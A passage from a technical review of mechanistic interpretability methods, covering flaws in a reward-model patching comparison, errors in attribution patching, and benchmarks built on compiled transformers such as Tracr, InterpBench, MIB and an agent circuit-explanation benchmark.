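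Nadaf's description of the patching code suggests a more likely explanation. The two responses in a pair usually differ in length, and the code copies activations position by position over the span that both sequences cover. Suppose the chosen response ends at position 120 and the rejected one at position 90. The patch replaces positions 1 to 90 but not position 120, where the head reads the score. An MLP processes each position separately, and no attention block follows MLP 31 to carry the changes to position 120. The measured effect of MLP 31 is therefore exactly zero, however much it contributes to the score. Changes to MLP 30 can reach the score only through the attention block in layer 31. If the rejected response is longer, the patch reaches the last token of the chosen response but inserts an activation from the middle of the rejected one.

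The same misalignment could inflate the early effects, because copying by position gives one word the MLP output computed for another. If the chosen response begins "Paris is" and the rejected one begins "The capital is", the patched run combines the initial vector for "Paris" with layer 0's output for "The", a combination no real text would produce. Similar mismatches follow at later positions.

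The largest effect, 30.3 points, is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs and exceeds the gap of almost 23 points in Skywork's apples example. Nadaf does not give the gap for the pair he patched. An effect can exceed the gap when other components normally cancel part of it, but one this large also suggests that the patch disrupted the model's processing of the text, rather than making the chosen response look like the rejected one.

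The description could be read more narrowly to mean that the code copies activations only over the shared prompt, but this would not explain the results. Each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the two runs have identical activations over the prompt, and copying them would have changed nothing at any layer.

If the code works as described, the correlations of −0.256 and −0.027 are weak evidence about how well contributions predict effects in these models. They also come from only three pairs per model, and the p-values ignore variation between pairs. For ArmoRM, the contributions also depend on the average row, which is an approximation.

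Part of the headline result still holds. Contributions and effects are different quantities, as the three-component example proves. Late MLPs also have the largest contributions, since MLP 31 was among the top ten blocks in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every quality and model in Nadaf's larger comparison. It is still unknown how much the two rankings disagree when the patch is correct. They may disagree a good deal, because so much of the network depends on its early layers.

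### Rerunning the comparison with aligned tokens

A rerun requires pairs whose tokens line up, such as two responses to the apples problem that differ only in one number. For natural pairs of different lengths, a researcher can patch just the last token, which is the same end-of-turn marker for every response in Llama's conversation format. This misses anything a component does at earlier tokens, so it is worth trying both last-token and all-token patching on the equal-length pairs.

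Three results are known in advance and can be used to check the code:

- Replacing all 64 outputs at the last token must produce the rejected response's score, because both runs start from the same initial vector there.
- Replacing MLP 31 alone must produce the score given by the formula above.
- Replacing any block at the last token while later blocks keep their original outputs must change the score by that block's contribution, apart from the change in the norm's divisor.

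*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used a check like the first of these on a generative model. Copying the input token and the outputs of all 1,600 attention heads from one run into another reproduced the first run's result with a median difference of 0.000.

Once the code passes, the researcher can let the later blocks recompute. The difference between the effects with and without recomputation is the indirect effect, the subject of Nadaf's account of compensation.

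Rounding limits how small an effect a researcher can measure. When Saha Roy repeated an identical run six times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.046, so single-head effects below about 0.14 were indistinguishable from zero. Skywork's scores are rounded too coarsely to measure small effects, so the researcher needs to recompute the final score in higher precision.

The rerun should also use more than one measure of agreement, because a rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of components that do almost nothing as to the order of the important ones. Jantsch and colleagues compared their own attribution method, which propagates the output direction backwards through the network, with exact patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Roughly 900 heads had almost no effect, and the rank correlation was 0.39 over all the heads but 0.905 over those with a real effect.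 The rerun could add the overlap between the two top-ten lists and the ordinary correlation of signed values. At Nadaf's half hour per pair, 100 pairs would take about two days on one graphics processor.

### Contributions and effects in a generative model

Saha Roy's study provides a sounder comparison, though not on a reward model. In it, Qwen3-14B reads hospital discharge summaries and writes diagnosis codes one character at a time. The measured output is how strongly the model prefers the character it wrote over the alternatives, which is a single number, like a reward.

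At ten such decisions in one summary, Saha Roy patched every head exactly, replacing each head's output with its average over the document. The heads' direct contributions were almost uncorrelated with the effects of patching them, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.07.

A larger comparison covered 1,959 choices between similar codes but included only heads that a gradient method had already picked out as important. The median rank correlation was 0.40. One head in the final layer had a contribution of 0.33 and an exact effect of 0.63. A head in layer 30 of 40 had a contribution of 0.05 and an exact effect of 0.27. As expected, the contribution missed most of the effect of the layer 30 head, which works through later layers.

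These results support Nadaf's warning against reading contributions as causes, but not the idea that the two are negatively related. They cover only attention heads.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching takes 1,024 runs for the heads of an 8B Llama model and far more for the latents of an SAE. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation and $a + \delta$ is its replacement, the estimate is

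$$r(a + \delta) - r(a) \approx \nabla_a r \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient passes through all the later layers, so the estimate includes indirect effects. In the three-component example, where everything is linear, it gives the exact removal effects, 4, 0 and 2. In a real network the slope changes between $a$ and $a + \delta$, and the estimate does not account for that change.

Suppose the reward levels off as an activation $a$ grows, with $r(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, and a replacement changes $a$ from 0 to 3.

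| Method | Estimated change in reward |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.95 |
| Attribution patching | 3.00 |
| One second-order correction | −1.50 |
| Five smaller steps, each corrected | 0.88 |
| Slope taken halfway | 0.67 |
| Average of the slopes at both ends | 1.57 |

Attribution patching assumes that the slope stays at its initial value of 1 for the whole move. The second-order correction adds $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point. Here the correction overshoots and makes the error slightly larger. Breaking the move into five steps removes most of the error, because the slope changes much less within each step.

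In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose both corrections. They calculate the second-order term with one extra backward pass, without computing the full matrix. They also argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component rather than from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature left errors above 750%.

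Their results table covers fourteen combinations of model and task, six of which appear below. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model has to continue with a larger number.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
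| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Pythia-410M shows the same overshoot as the levelling-off curve. The factual recall results are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope over points along the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$, left an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B with ten points, almost the same as the five-step correction. With enough points, either method must give the exact effect, because the integral of the slope is the change in the output. Since their errors are nearly equal, both methods have probably converged, and the remaining 41% is probably not due to curvature. The gradient and the patch may correspond to slightly different interventions,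 or the output may jump somewhere between the sampled points.

Zhang and Wang also offer a warning sign, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a r \cdot \delta|}.$$

The ratio is 1.5 for the levelling-off curve. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. The threshold is therefore better for choosing which components to patch exactly than for rejecting estimates. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

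*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives a related result for datasets that include every swap in both directions. The second-order errors then cancel, and to leading order the remaining error is −2 times the error from using the slope at the halfway point. The last two rows of the curve example roughly fit this relation, with errors of 0.62 and −0.28.

A reward model is convenient for testing all these estimates because the formula above gives the exact effect for MLP 31 without rerunning the model.

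#### How well the estimates match exact patching

Attribution accuracy varies widely between studies. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between attribution patching and exact patching of single heads, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. But the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so their full rankings were not interchangeable.

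Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched layers in the part of each model that generates actions. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. In several layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted almost no effect from swapping directions, but exact patching found a large negative effect. Leaving out those cases raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, but the ordinary correlation stayed at about 0.10.

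Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the method's reliability depends on the model. They may be right, but a bug in the code can also make the method look unreliable. In the diagnosis-code study, Saha Roy's first implementation accidentally stopped the gradient from passing through later attention layers, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects. Fixing the bug raised the correlation to 0.84 on the same test, and the 20 heads ranked highest then accounted for 92% of the effect of the true top 20, up from 48%.

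Checking MLP 31 would not have exposed this fault, because no attention layer comes after it. Exact patches of a few early components would have been more likely to do so. When a new model shows a low correlation, researchers should make such patches before attributing it to the architecture.

### Matching the score to the intervention

Even a good approximation can fail if the experiment used to judge it measures a different quantity. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this on a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 64 cell types and 604 adjustable-strength connections between types, few enough to intervene on each connection separately.

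Dhawan measured how intervening on connections in ten trained versions of the model affected two behaviours: detecting the direction of a moving grating, and a reversed response to a grating whose light and dark stripes kept switching. Each intervention either removed a connection's signal or replaced it with the connection's average signal on other stimuli or its signal during the other behaviour. Dhawan then compared the measured effects with attribution patching scores designed for the same intervention or for a different one.

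| Score designed for | Replacement in the experiment | Rank correlation, first behaviour | Rank correlation, second behaviour | True top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| Average | Average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.279 | −0.033 | 9.6 |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.813 | 0.762 | 11.4 |

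Using the score designed for replacement with zero to predict the effect of replacement with an average reduced the mean rank correlation from 0.872 to 0.126. The mismatch had less effect on finding the most important connections, as the score still identified almost 10 of the top 20, compared with 13 without the mismatch. A researcher can therefore tolerate some mismatch when making a shortlist, but not when comparing effect sizes.

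Matching also helped some methods more than others. Integrated gradients, adapted to the averaged replacement, reached only 0.565 and 0.385 on the two behaviours. Dhawan's version scaled all 604 connections together along the path, while the experiments changed one connection at a time, so a partial mismatch remained.

The same mistake is easy to make with a reward model. A component's contribution to a single response, $w_r \cdot u_c$, is the direct effect of replacing its output with zero. The direct effect of replacing it with the rejected response's output is $w_r \cdot (u_c - u_r)$. Comparing the first quantity with the measured effect of a swap between responses would show a disagreement even in a network with no indirect effects.

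### Scores for input tokens

Researchers have long tested methods that score parts of the input, such as pixels or words, by planting a signal whose role they know, like the second object in Yona and Greenfeld's pictures. Later tests on text models often use interventions instead. Jantsch and colleagues blanked out the tokens that each method rated most important, separately blanked out all the others, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. On questions about a paragraph, the plain gradient had a combined score of −3.3 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worse than the 1.8 for a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored 61.6. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also compared integrated gradients with the effects of removing tokens. Agreement was weaker when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low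 scores, which noise affects more. A planted signal would still be useful for testing attribution on a reward model. A developer could add a fixed phrase to the preferred responses in the training data, confirm that the phrase now raises the reward, and check whether the attribution method highlights it.

### Choosing a replacement and checking it

The choice of replacement determines what a patching experiment measures. Suppose a component adds 5 points to the score of every response. Replacing its output with zero has an effect of 5, while replacing it with its average has no effect. Both figures are correct, but the component never changes which response the model prefers. For studying preferences, it therefore makes sense to replace the component's output on one response with its output on the other, provided that the tokens line up. An average over other prompts is better suited to studying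 why one response scored unusually high.

An average can carry information that the researcher meant to remove. In the fly model, Dhawan found that averaging a connection's signal over the same stimulus preserved information about that stimulus. When these averages replaced the signals of all other connections, a search found small sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output, because the averages had already supplied the information about the stimulus. For the main experiments, Dhawan used averages from stimuli that moved in other directions.

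Averaging a component's output over the tokens of a single response can cause the same problem in a reward model. If the response is rude throughout, the average may still encode rudeness, and replacing the last token's output with that average will remove little of it. Saha Roy also averages over the same document, so the effects measure what a head adds at one decision beyond its usual output in that document.

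Setting a component to zero avoids this problem, but zero may be far from anything the component normally produces. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own tests, which set components to zero, so they also compared their scores with exact patching.

Nadaf's library includes a check for unusual activations, but he does not report using it in the attribution comparison. The check measures how far a patched output $a$ lies from the component's normal outputs, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

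$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the code flags any output with $D$ above 2, a threshold that suits one dimension but not 4,096. For Gaussian data, the average $D^2$ equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary output has a $D$ of about 64. Unless the code rescales the distance, it would flag practically everything. The estimate of $\Sigma$ also has no inverse unless it is based on more than 4,096 samples. A better threshold would come from the distances of ordinary outputs held out when estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

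The check then labels a flagged patch as probably spurious if its effect is at least a tenth of the score gap. This would discount the components with large effects, whether or not those effects are genuine.

Even with a better threshold, the check would probably miss the misaligned patches in the early layers. When a patch gives "Paris" the MLP output for "The", that output is normal for MLP 0, and only its combination with the initial vector for "Paris" is abnormal. To detect this, the researcher has to measure the distance on the residual stream after the patched block and compare it with the distances for unpatched responses.

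## Testing methods on models with a known algorithm

Researchers build a compiled model by writing a program and converting it into transformer weights, so they know every step of the computation from input to output. They can therefore check claims about early components, which they can't do with a reward head because it specifies only the last step.

### Compiling a small program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler for programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. Select-and-aggregate operations pick a set of positions for each position and average a value over them, as an attention head does. Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

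```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr turns this into weights in six steps:

1. It traces the code into a graph, in which the tokens feed `is_x`, and `is_x` and the positions feed `frac_prevs`.
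2. It lists the values each variable can take. In a text of up to four tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. The first line becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, and the other two become one attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers. Attention and MLP blocks alternate, starting with attention, and the head needs the marks, so the lookup table goes into MLP 1 and the head into attention 2. Attention 1 and MLP 2 do nothing.
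5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others. This model needs 14, of which 12 hold the input and the remaining two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The attention weights have to imitate an exact selection. Tracr gives selected positions an attention score of 100 and unselected ones a score of 0, so after the softmax an unselected position gets about $e^{-100}$ times the weight of a selected one. A token at the start of the text has a score of 50 and receives attention only when the program selects nothing else. On the text "x a c x", the two working blocks write these values:

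| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, written by MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, written by attention 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The model's readout is the `frac_prevs` dimension. Someone who knew only the readout would see attention 2 directly contributing the whole output and MLP 1 directly contributing nothing, although the output depends entirely on MLP 1. A researcher who also knows the program can check a list of important components at every layer.

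In this program, a probe can also be perfectly accurate without matching the direction the model uses. After MLP 1, the stream contains each "x" twice, once in the input dimensions and once in `is_x`. A probe can detect "x" perfectly from either copy, but attention 2 reads only `is_x`. A probe that splits its weight equally between the two is just as accurate, but its cosine with the `is_x` direction is 0.71.

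### Two programs with the same outputs

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) used Tracr to show that models with the same outputs can compute them differently. Lžičař wrote two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b", one in a single step and one that first works out each condition separately. The compiled models gave the same outputs at all 98 positions across the 30 possible inputs.

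At four intermediate steps, Lžičař removed the pair of directions that the compiler had used and recorded how the output changed. He then tested how well he could reproduce that change on new inputs by adjusting the strengths of different pairs of directions. The compiler's pair reproduced it almost exactly. Pairs belonging to other variables left a relative error of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs left between 0.009 and 0.058. But at the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one, so the test could distinguish correct from incorrect pairs only at the intermediate steps.

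The result also depends on restricting the interventions to independent changes in the strengths of the two directions. When Lžičař allowed any mixture within each pair, the test no longer singled out the correct pair in three of the four cases.

### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Tracr aligns variables with individual coordinates, which a trained network need not do, so a person can often read the algorithm off a compiled model's activations without any interpretability method. Tracr also reserves dimensions for a variable in every layer, even where nothing uses it, and most of the weights and activations are zero. Attention heads either select a token or ignore it, and the models have no normalisation. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar".

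They tried to make the models more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training one projection matrix and freezing everything else. The "x" counter still worked in 6 dimensions instead of 14. The projection discarded the unneeded input tokens and made some of the position markers overlap.

Compressing a compiled model with gradient descent can change its algorithm, as happened with a sorting program. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used one dimension per position. Because the algorithm had changed slightly, the original program was no longer an exact reference for checking a method's results.

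### Training a realistic model to follow a known circuit

InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, trains new transformers from scratch and uses the compiled model only as a teacher, so the new models have ordinary-looking weights. Each new model has more attention heads than the compiled one, up to four per layer. Each component that the compiled model uses corresponds to a component in the same layer of the new model, and the remaining components are supposed to have no effect on the output.

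Training on correct outputs alone would not enforce this correspondence, so Gupta and colleagues also train on interventions. Let $C$ be the compiled model and $N$ the new one, and write $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the output of $N$ on an input $b$ when component $V$ has the activation it would have on another input $s$. Training pushes the new model towards two conditions:

$$N_{V' \leftarrow s}(b) = C_{V \leftarrow s}(b), \qquad N_{U \leftarrow s}(b) = y_b.$$

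The first applies to every component $V$ of the circuit and its counterpart $V'$. The second applies to every component $U$ outside the circuit and requires the output to stay at the correct answer $y_b$.

When the compiled "x" counter runs on $b$ = "x a c x" with the MLP 1 activation from $s$ = "a x x a", the marks become 0, 1, 1, 0, and the model returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new model must return the same numbers when we swap its own MLP 1 activation in the same way. Swapping the activation of a spare head must leave the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, which is the correct output for $b$.

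Interchange intervention training, an existing method, uses only the first condition. Gupta and colleagues found that it lets spare components take over part of the computation. They added the second condition and called the new method strict interchange intervention training. They trained the 16 main models until both conditions held on every validation example, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

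The weights of InterpBench models are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. InterpBench models also behave more like ordinary models under circuit discovery than compiled models do. When the researchers removed the components that one discovery method had rejected, the loss of accuracy in InterpBench models tracked the loss in ordinary models more closely than the loss in compiled models did.

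The known circuit correctly predicts the effects of only some interventions. Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit, or replacing it with an average, has almost no effect, but setting it to zero can change the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, or that zero is an unreliable replacement. The two training conditions are enough to explain the effect, because both allow a head outside the circuit to add the same constant on every input. A method that scores components by setting them to zero could therefore be marked wrong for correctly detecting that constant.

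### Which discovery methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC over connections, the probability that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. They compared five methods on the 16 main models:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) tests connections by intervention and removes those that hardly affect the output.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. One version masks components and another masks connections.
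- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient, and a slower version uses integrated gradients.

ACDC performed best, though the difference between it and integrated gradients was not statistically significant. Masking connections was a close third. Masking components did clearly worse than ACDC, although the two had performed about equally in earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Plain edge attribution patching performed poorly.

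That last failure may be due more to the models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suggest that training to perfect accuracy caused them. Small gradients would hurt the plain method most, because integrated gradients do not depend on the slope at a single point.

Two newer methods are competitive with these five. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network on InterpBench models with their answer keys and applied it to 16 models it had not seen. Its median AUROC was 0.946. PGExplainer, a method they adapted from research on graph networks, reached 0.950 without answer keys. When they stopped the graph network from passing information between connections, its median fell only to 0.926, so it could recognise most circuit connections individually. It may have partly learned to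 detect the effect of strict training on spare components, a cue that ordinary models would lack.

Tan and colleagues also found that many of the benchmark's models have duplicate circuits. Of the 84 models based on compiled programs, they excluded one as defective and 48 as duplicates, leaving at most 35 different circuits. Different programs often compile to the same circuit, so an average over all 84 models counts some circuits many times.

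### Benchmarking on ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mainly uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, none of which was built for testing interpretability methods. Both tracks use indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The second track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

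#### The circuit track

Nobody has the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness. If $m$ is how strongly a network prefers the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal C$ in a model $\mathcal N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\mathcal C)$ comes from a run in which everything outside the circuit has its activation from another input, and $m(\varnothing)$ from a run in which every component does. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes. One summary score is the average distance of $f$ from 1, so lower is better. Another is the average of $f$ itself, which favours circuits that perform the task well.

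The only part of the benchmark with ground truth is one extra model, which the researchers trained to use a known circuit for indirect object identification. The table compares the AUROC for this model with the distance score on the same task in three ordinary models.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
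| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching, swapped inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Information flow (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

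Attribution and mask methods score highest on faithfulness, and integrated gradients over inputs does best on average across the tasks. The ranking is different on the known circuit, where integrated gradients over inputs ties with information flow, which only measures how similar one component's output is to another's input. On Llama, information flow does worse than random.

One constructed model is not enough to settle the disagreement. Random scores should have an AUROC of 0.5 but averaged 0.44 over three runs, so noise or how the score is calculated can shift a result by several hundredths. Most gaps between the leading methods are no larger than that.

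The 0.28 for exact patching is much too low to be noise of that size. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. But too few examples should pull the score towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, almost the same as the score for attribution patching, which estimates the same effects. A reversed sign in the calculation, or circuit connections that mostly lower the measured preference, would better explain the score. On GPT-2 the same method had the best distance score in the table, so that column alone would not have revealed a problem.

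A wrong circuit can also get a perfect faithfulness score. In the three-component network used earlier to separate contributions from effects, E feeds A and B, and B makes up for A when A is missing. Removing A leaves the reward at 4, so a circuit of E and B has a faithfulness of 1, even though A normally supplies half of the reward.

#### The causal variable track

In the other track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables inside the model. For addition, they might propose that the model stores whether to carry a one. To test a candidate location, they run the model on 17 + 25 and replace the activation there with the one from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the location holds the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

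Distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions to make these swaps succeed, performed best overall. The other methods start from features chosen in advance and learn which to swap. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Features | Position of the right option, colours | Position of the right option, science | Carry | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
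| Alignment search | 77 | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Single coordinates ("neurons") | 66 | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Principal components | 53 | 72 | 37 | 48 |
| SAE latents | 58 | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 47 | 35 | 47 |

SAE latents did worse than plain coordinates in all four columns. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, across the benchmark, SAE latents are no better than neurons. This is consistent with the poor recovery by several SAE designs on synthetic data, though the benchmark tested only two public collections of SAEs. Alignment search has an advantage over every alternative because its directions are trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring.

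None of these tests can be checked against a known algorithm, because the algorithms are hypotheses about what the models do. The low scores for the carry could mean that the methods failed to find it, or that the models add without one. Mueller and colleagues allow for both, and also suggest that the model may store the carry in a form that no set of directions can isolate. If the model were compiled from an addition program that uses a carry, low scores could only mean that the methods failed to find it.

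#### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from outside teams. In the circuit track, one team combined the scores of several methods, which raised the average faithfulness score on GPT-2 from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs to 2.43, and on Qwen from 1.63 to 1.88. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign between resamples of the data, and matched or slightly improved the best distance scores in several cases.

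A score of 2.43 means that the circuits preferred the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that support the answer, but they leave out components that oppose it, so they describe the model's computation poorly. None of the new circuit methods has a result on the model with the known circuit, so the reported gains are only in faithfulness.

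In the other track, a team added nonlinear steps to the training of alignment search. On Llama, the score for a city's country rose from 58 to 70 and the score for its continent from 75 to 84, but the score for the carry did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, a long-standing problem with flexible probes. A compiled model that can be shown to lack a variable would test for this directly, since any method that "finds" the variable there must have supplied it.

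### Asking language models to explain a circuit

Finding a circuit does not show what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) adapts InterpBench to test whether agents can explain those parts. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components. An agent receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It examines each component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening, then describes the whole task. The known program that each circuit implements supplies the correct answers. Two language models grade the written descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

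| Model | Role label | Component description | Task description | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The five role labels can often be guessed from the component type. Their counts match the component types exactly, so the 43 attention components appear to be 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers", while 72 of the 120 MLPs are "mappers". Calling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would score 0.64 without running anything. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best agents earned less than 60% of the available marks on them.

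The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they failed more often at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code crashed. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini's task score fell from 0.83 to 0.69, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 0.63 to 0.60. On a subset of 31 circuits, the coding agent Claude Code described the task as well as the full procedure did, without following the prescribed stages. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the model. An agent can therefore describe the task correctly from the examples alone, so a correct description is weak evidence that it understood the circuit.

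Khan and colleagues then tried the three stronger agents on a 10-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude explained 8 components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained 6. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's output projected strongly onto the answer, again confusing contributions with effects. The test covered only ten components, and the reference answers came from the researchers' own interventions, but the reversal suggests that a ranking on constructed circuits may not hold on natural ones.

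### Whether constructed models are too clean

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a continuing concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are very small and that each carries out only one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. They reply that InterpBench is a "worst-case analysis", because a method that cannot find the circuit in such a simple model will not give faithful results on a large one.

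The argument that failing an easy test counts for more than passing it assumes that sound methods will pass it. Edge attribution patching shows how this assumption can fail. It did poorly on Gupta and colleagues' models, probably because those models have unusually small gradients, yet it scored 0.73 on the other known circuit and came close to the best methods on several ordinary models. Lindner and colleagues had already written that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. Before counting a failure against a method, researchers should check whether the way the model was built caused it.

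Realistic training answers the part of the objection that concerns weights, but it is hard to do. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 models to the benchmark with the same procedure, and 21 of them did not reproduce their program's behaviour.

Another part of the objection is that trained networks may not compute anything like a short program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of Tracr by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to cut each program down to the part that was needed. They often recovered simple, readable programs from models that generalised to longer inputs. Compiled algorithms can therefore resemble learned ones, at least on the algorithmic and formal-language tasks in the paper.

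A compiled model contains little besides the known algorithm. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distills a compiled algorithm into a pretrained language model, so a method has to find it among everything else the model does. The model might already perform the task another way, however, so researchers would have to confirm that it uses the injected algorithm.

### What reward models add and what they lack

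A production reward model provides the scale and ordinary training that constructed models lack. InterpBench's model for indirect object identification has 24 attention heads and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, while Skywork's 8B model has 1,024 heads and 4,096 dimensions. Skywork's model was pretrained and then trained on human preferences, with no extra conditions to keep unused components from affecting the output. Reward models also contain normalisation, which the InterpBench models omit, following Tracr's design. A method could therefore pass every InterpBench test while mishandling the final norm, but comparing its results with a reward model's exact score would reveal the mistake.

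The path from input to reward in a reward model is unknown. If an attribution method ranks an attention head in layer 9 of Skywork first, knowing the reward head doesn't tell us whether the ranking is right. Patching measures the effect of one intervention on the attention head, but we have no reference for what that head computes or which later components use it. For a model compiled from a program that counts "x"s, the program specifies both.

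## Applying the results to probes of generative models

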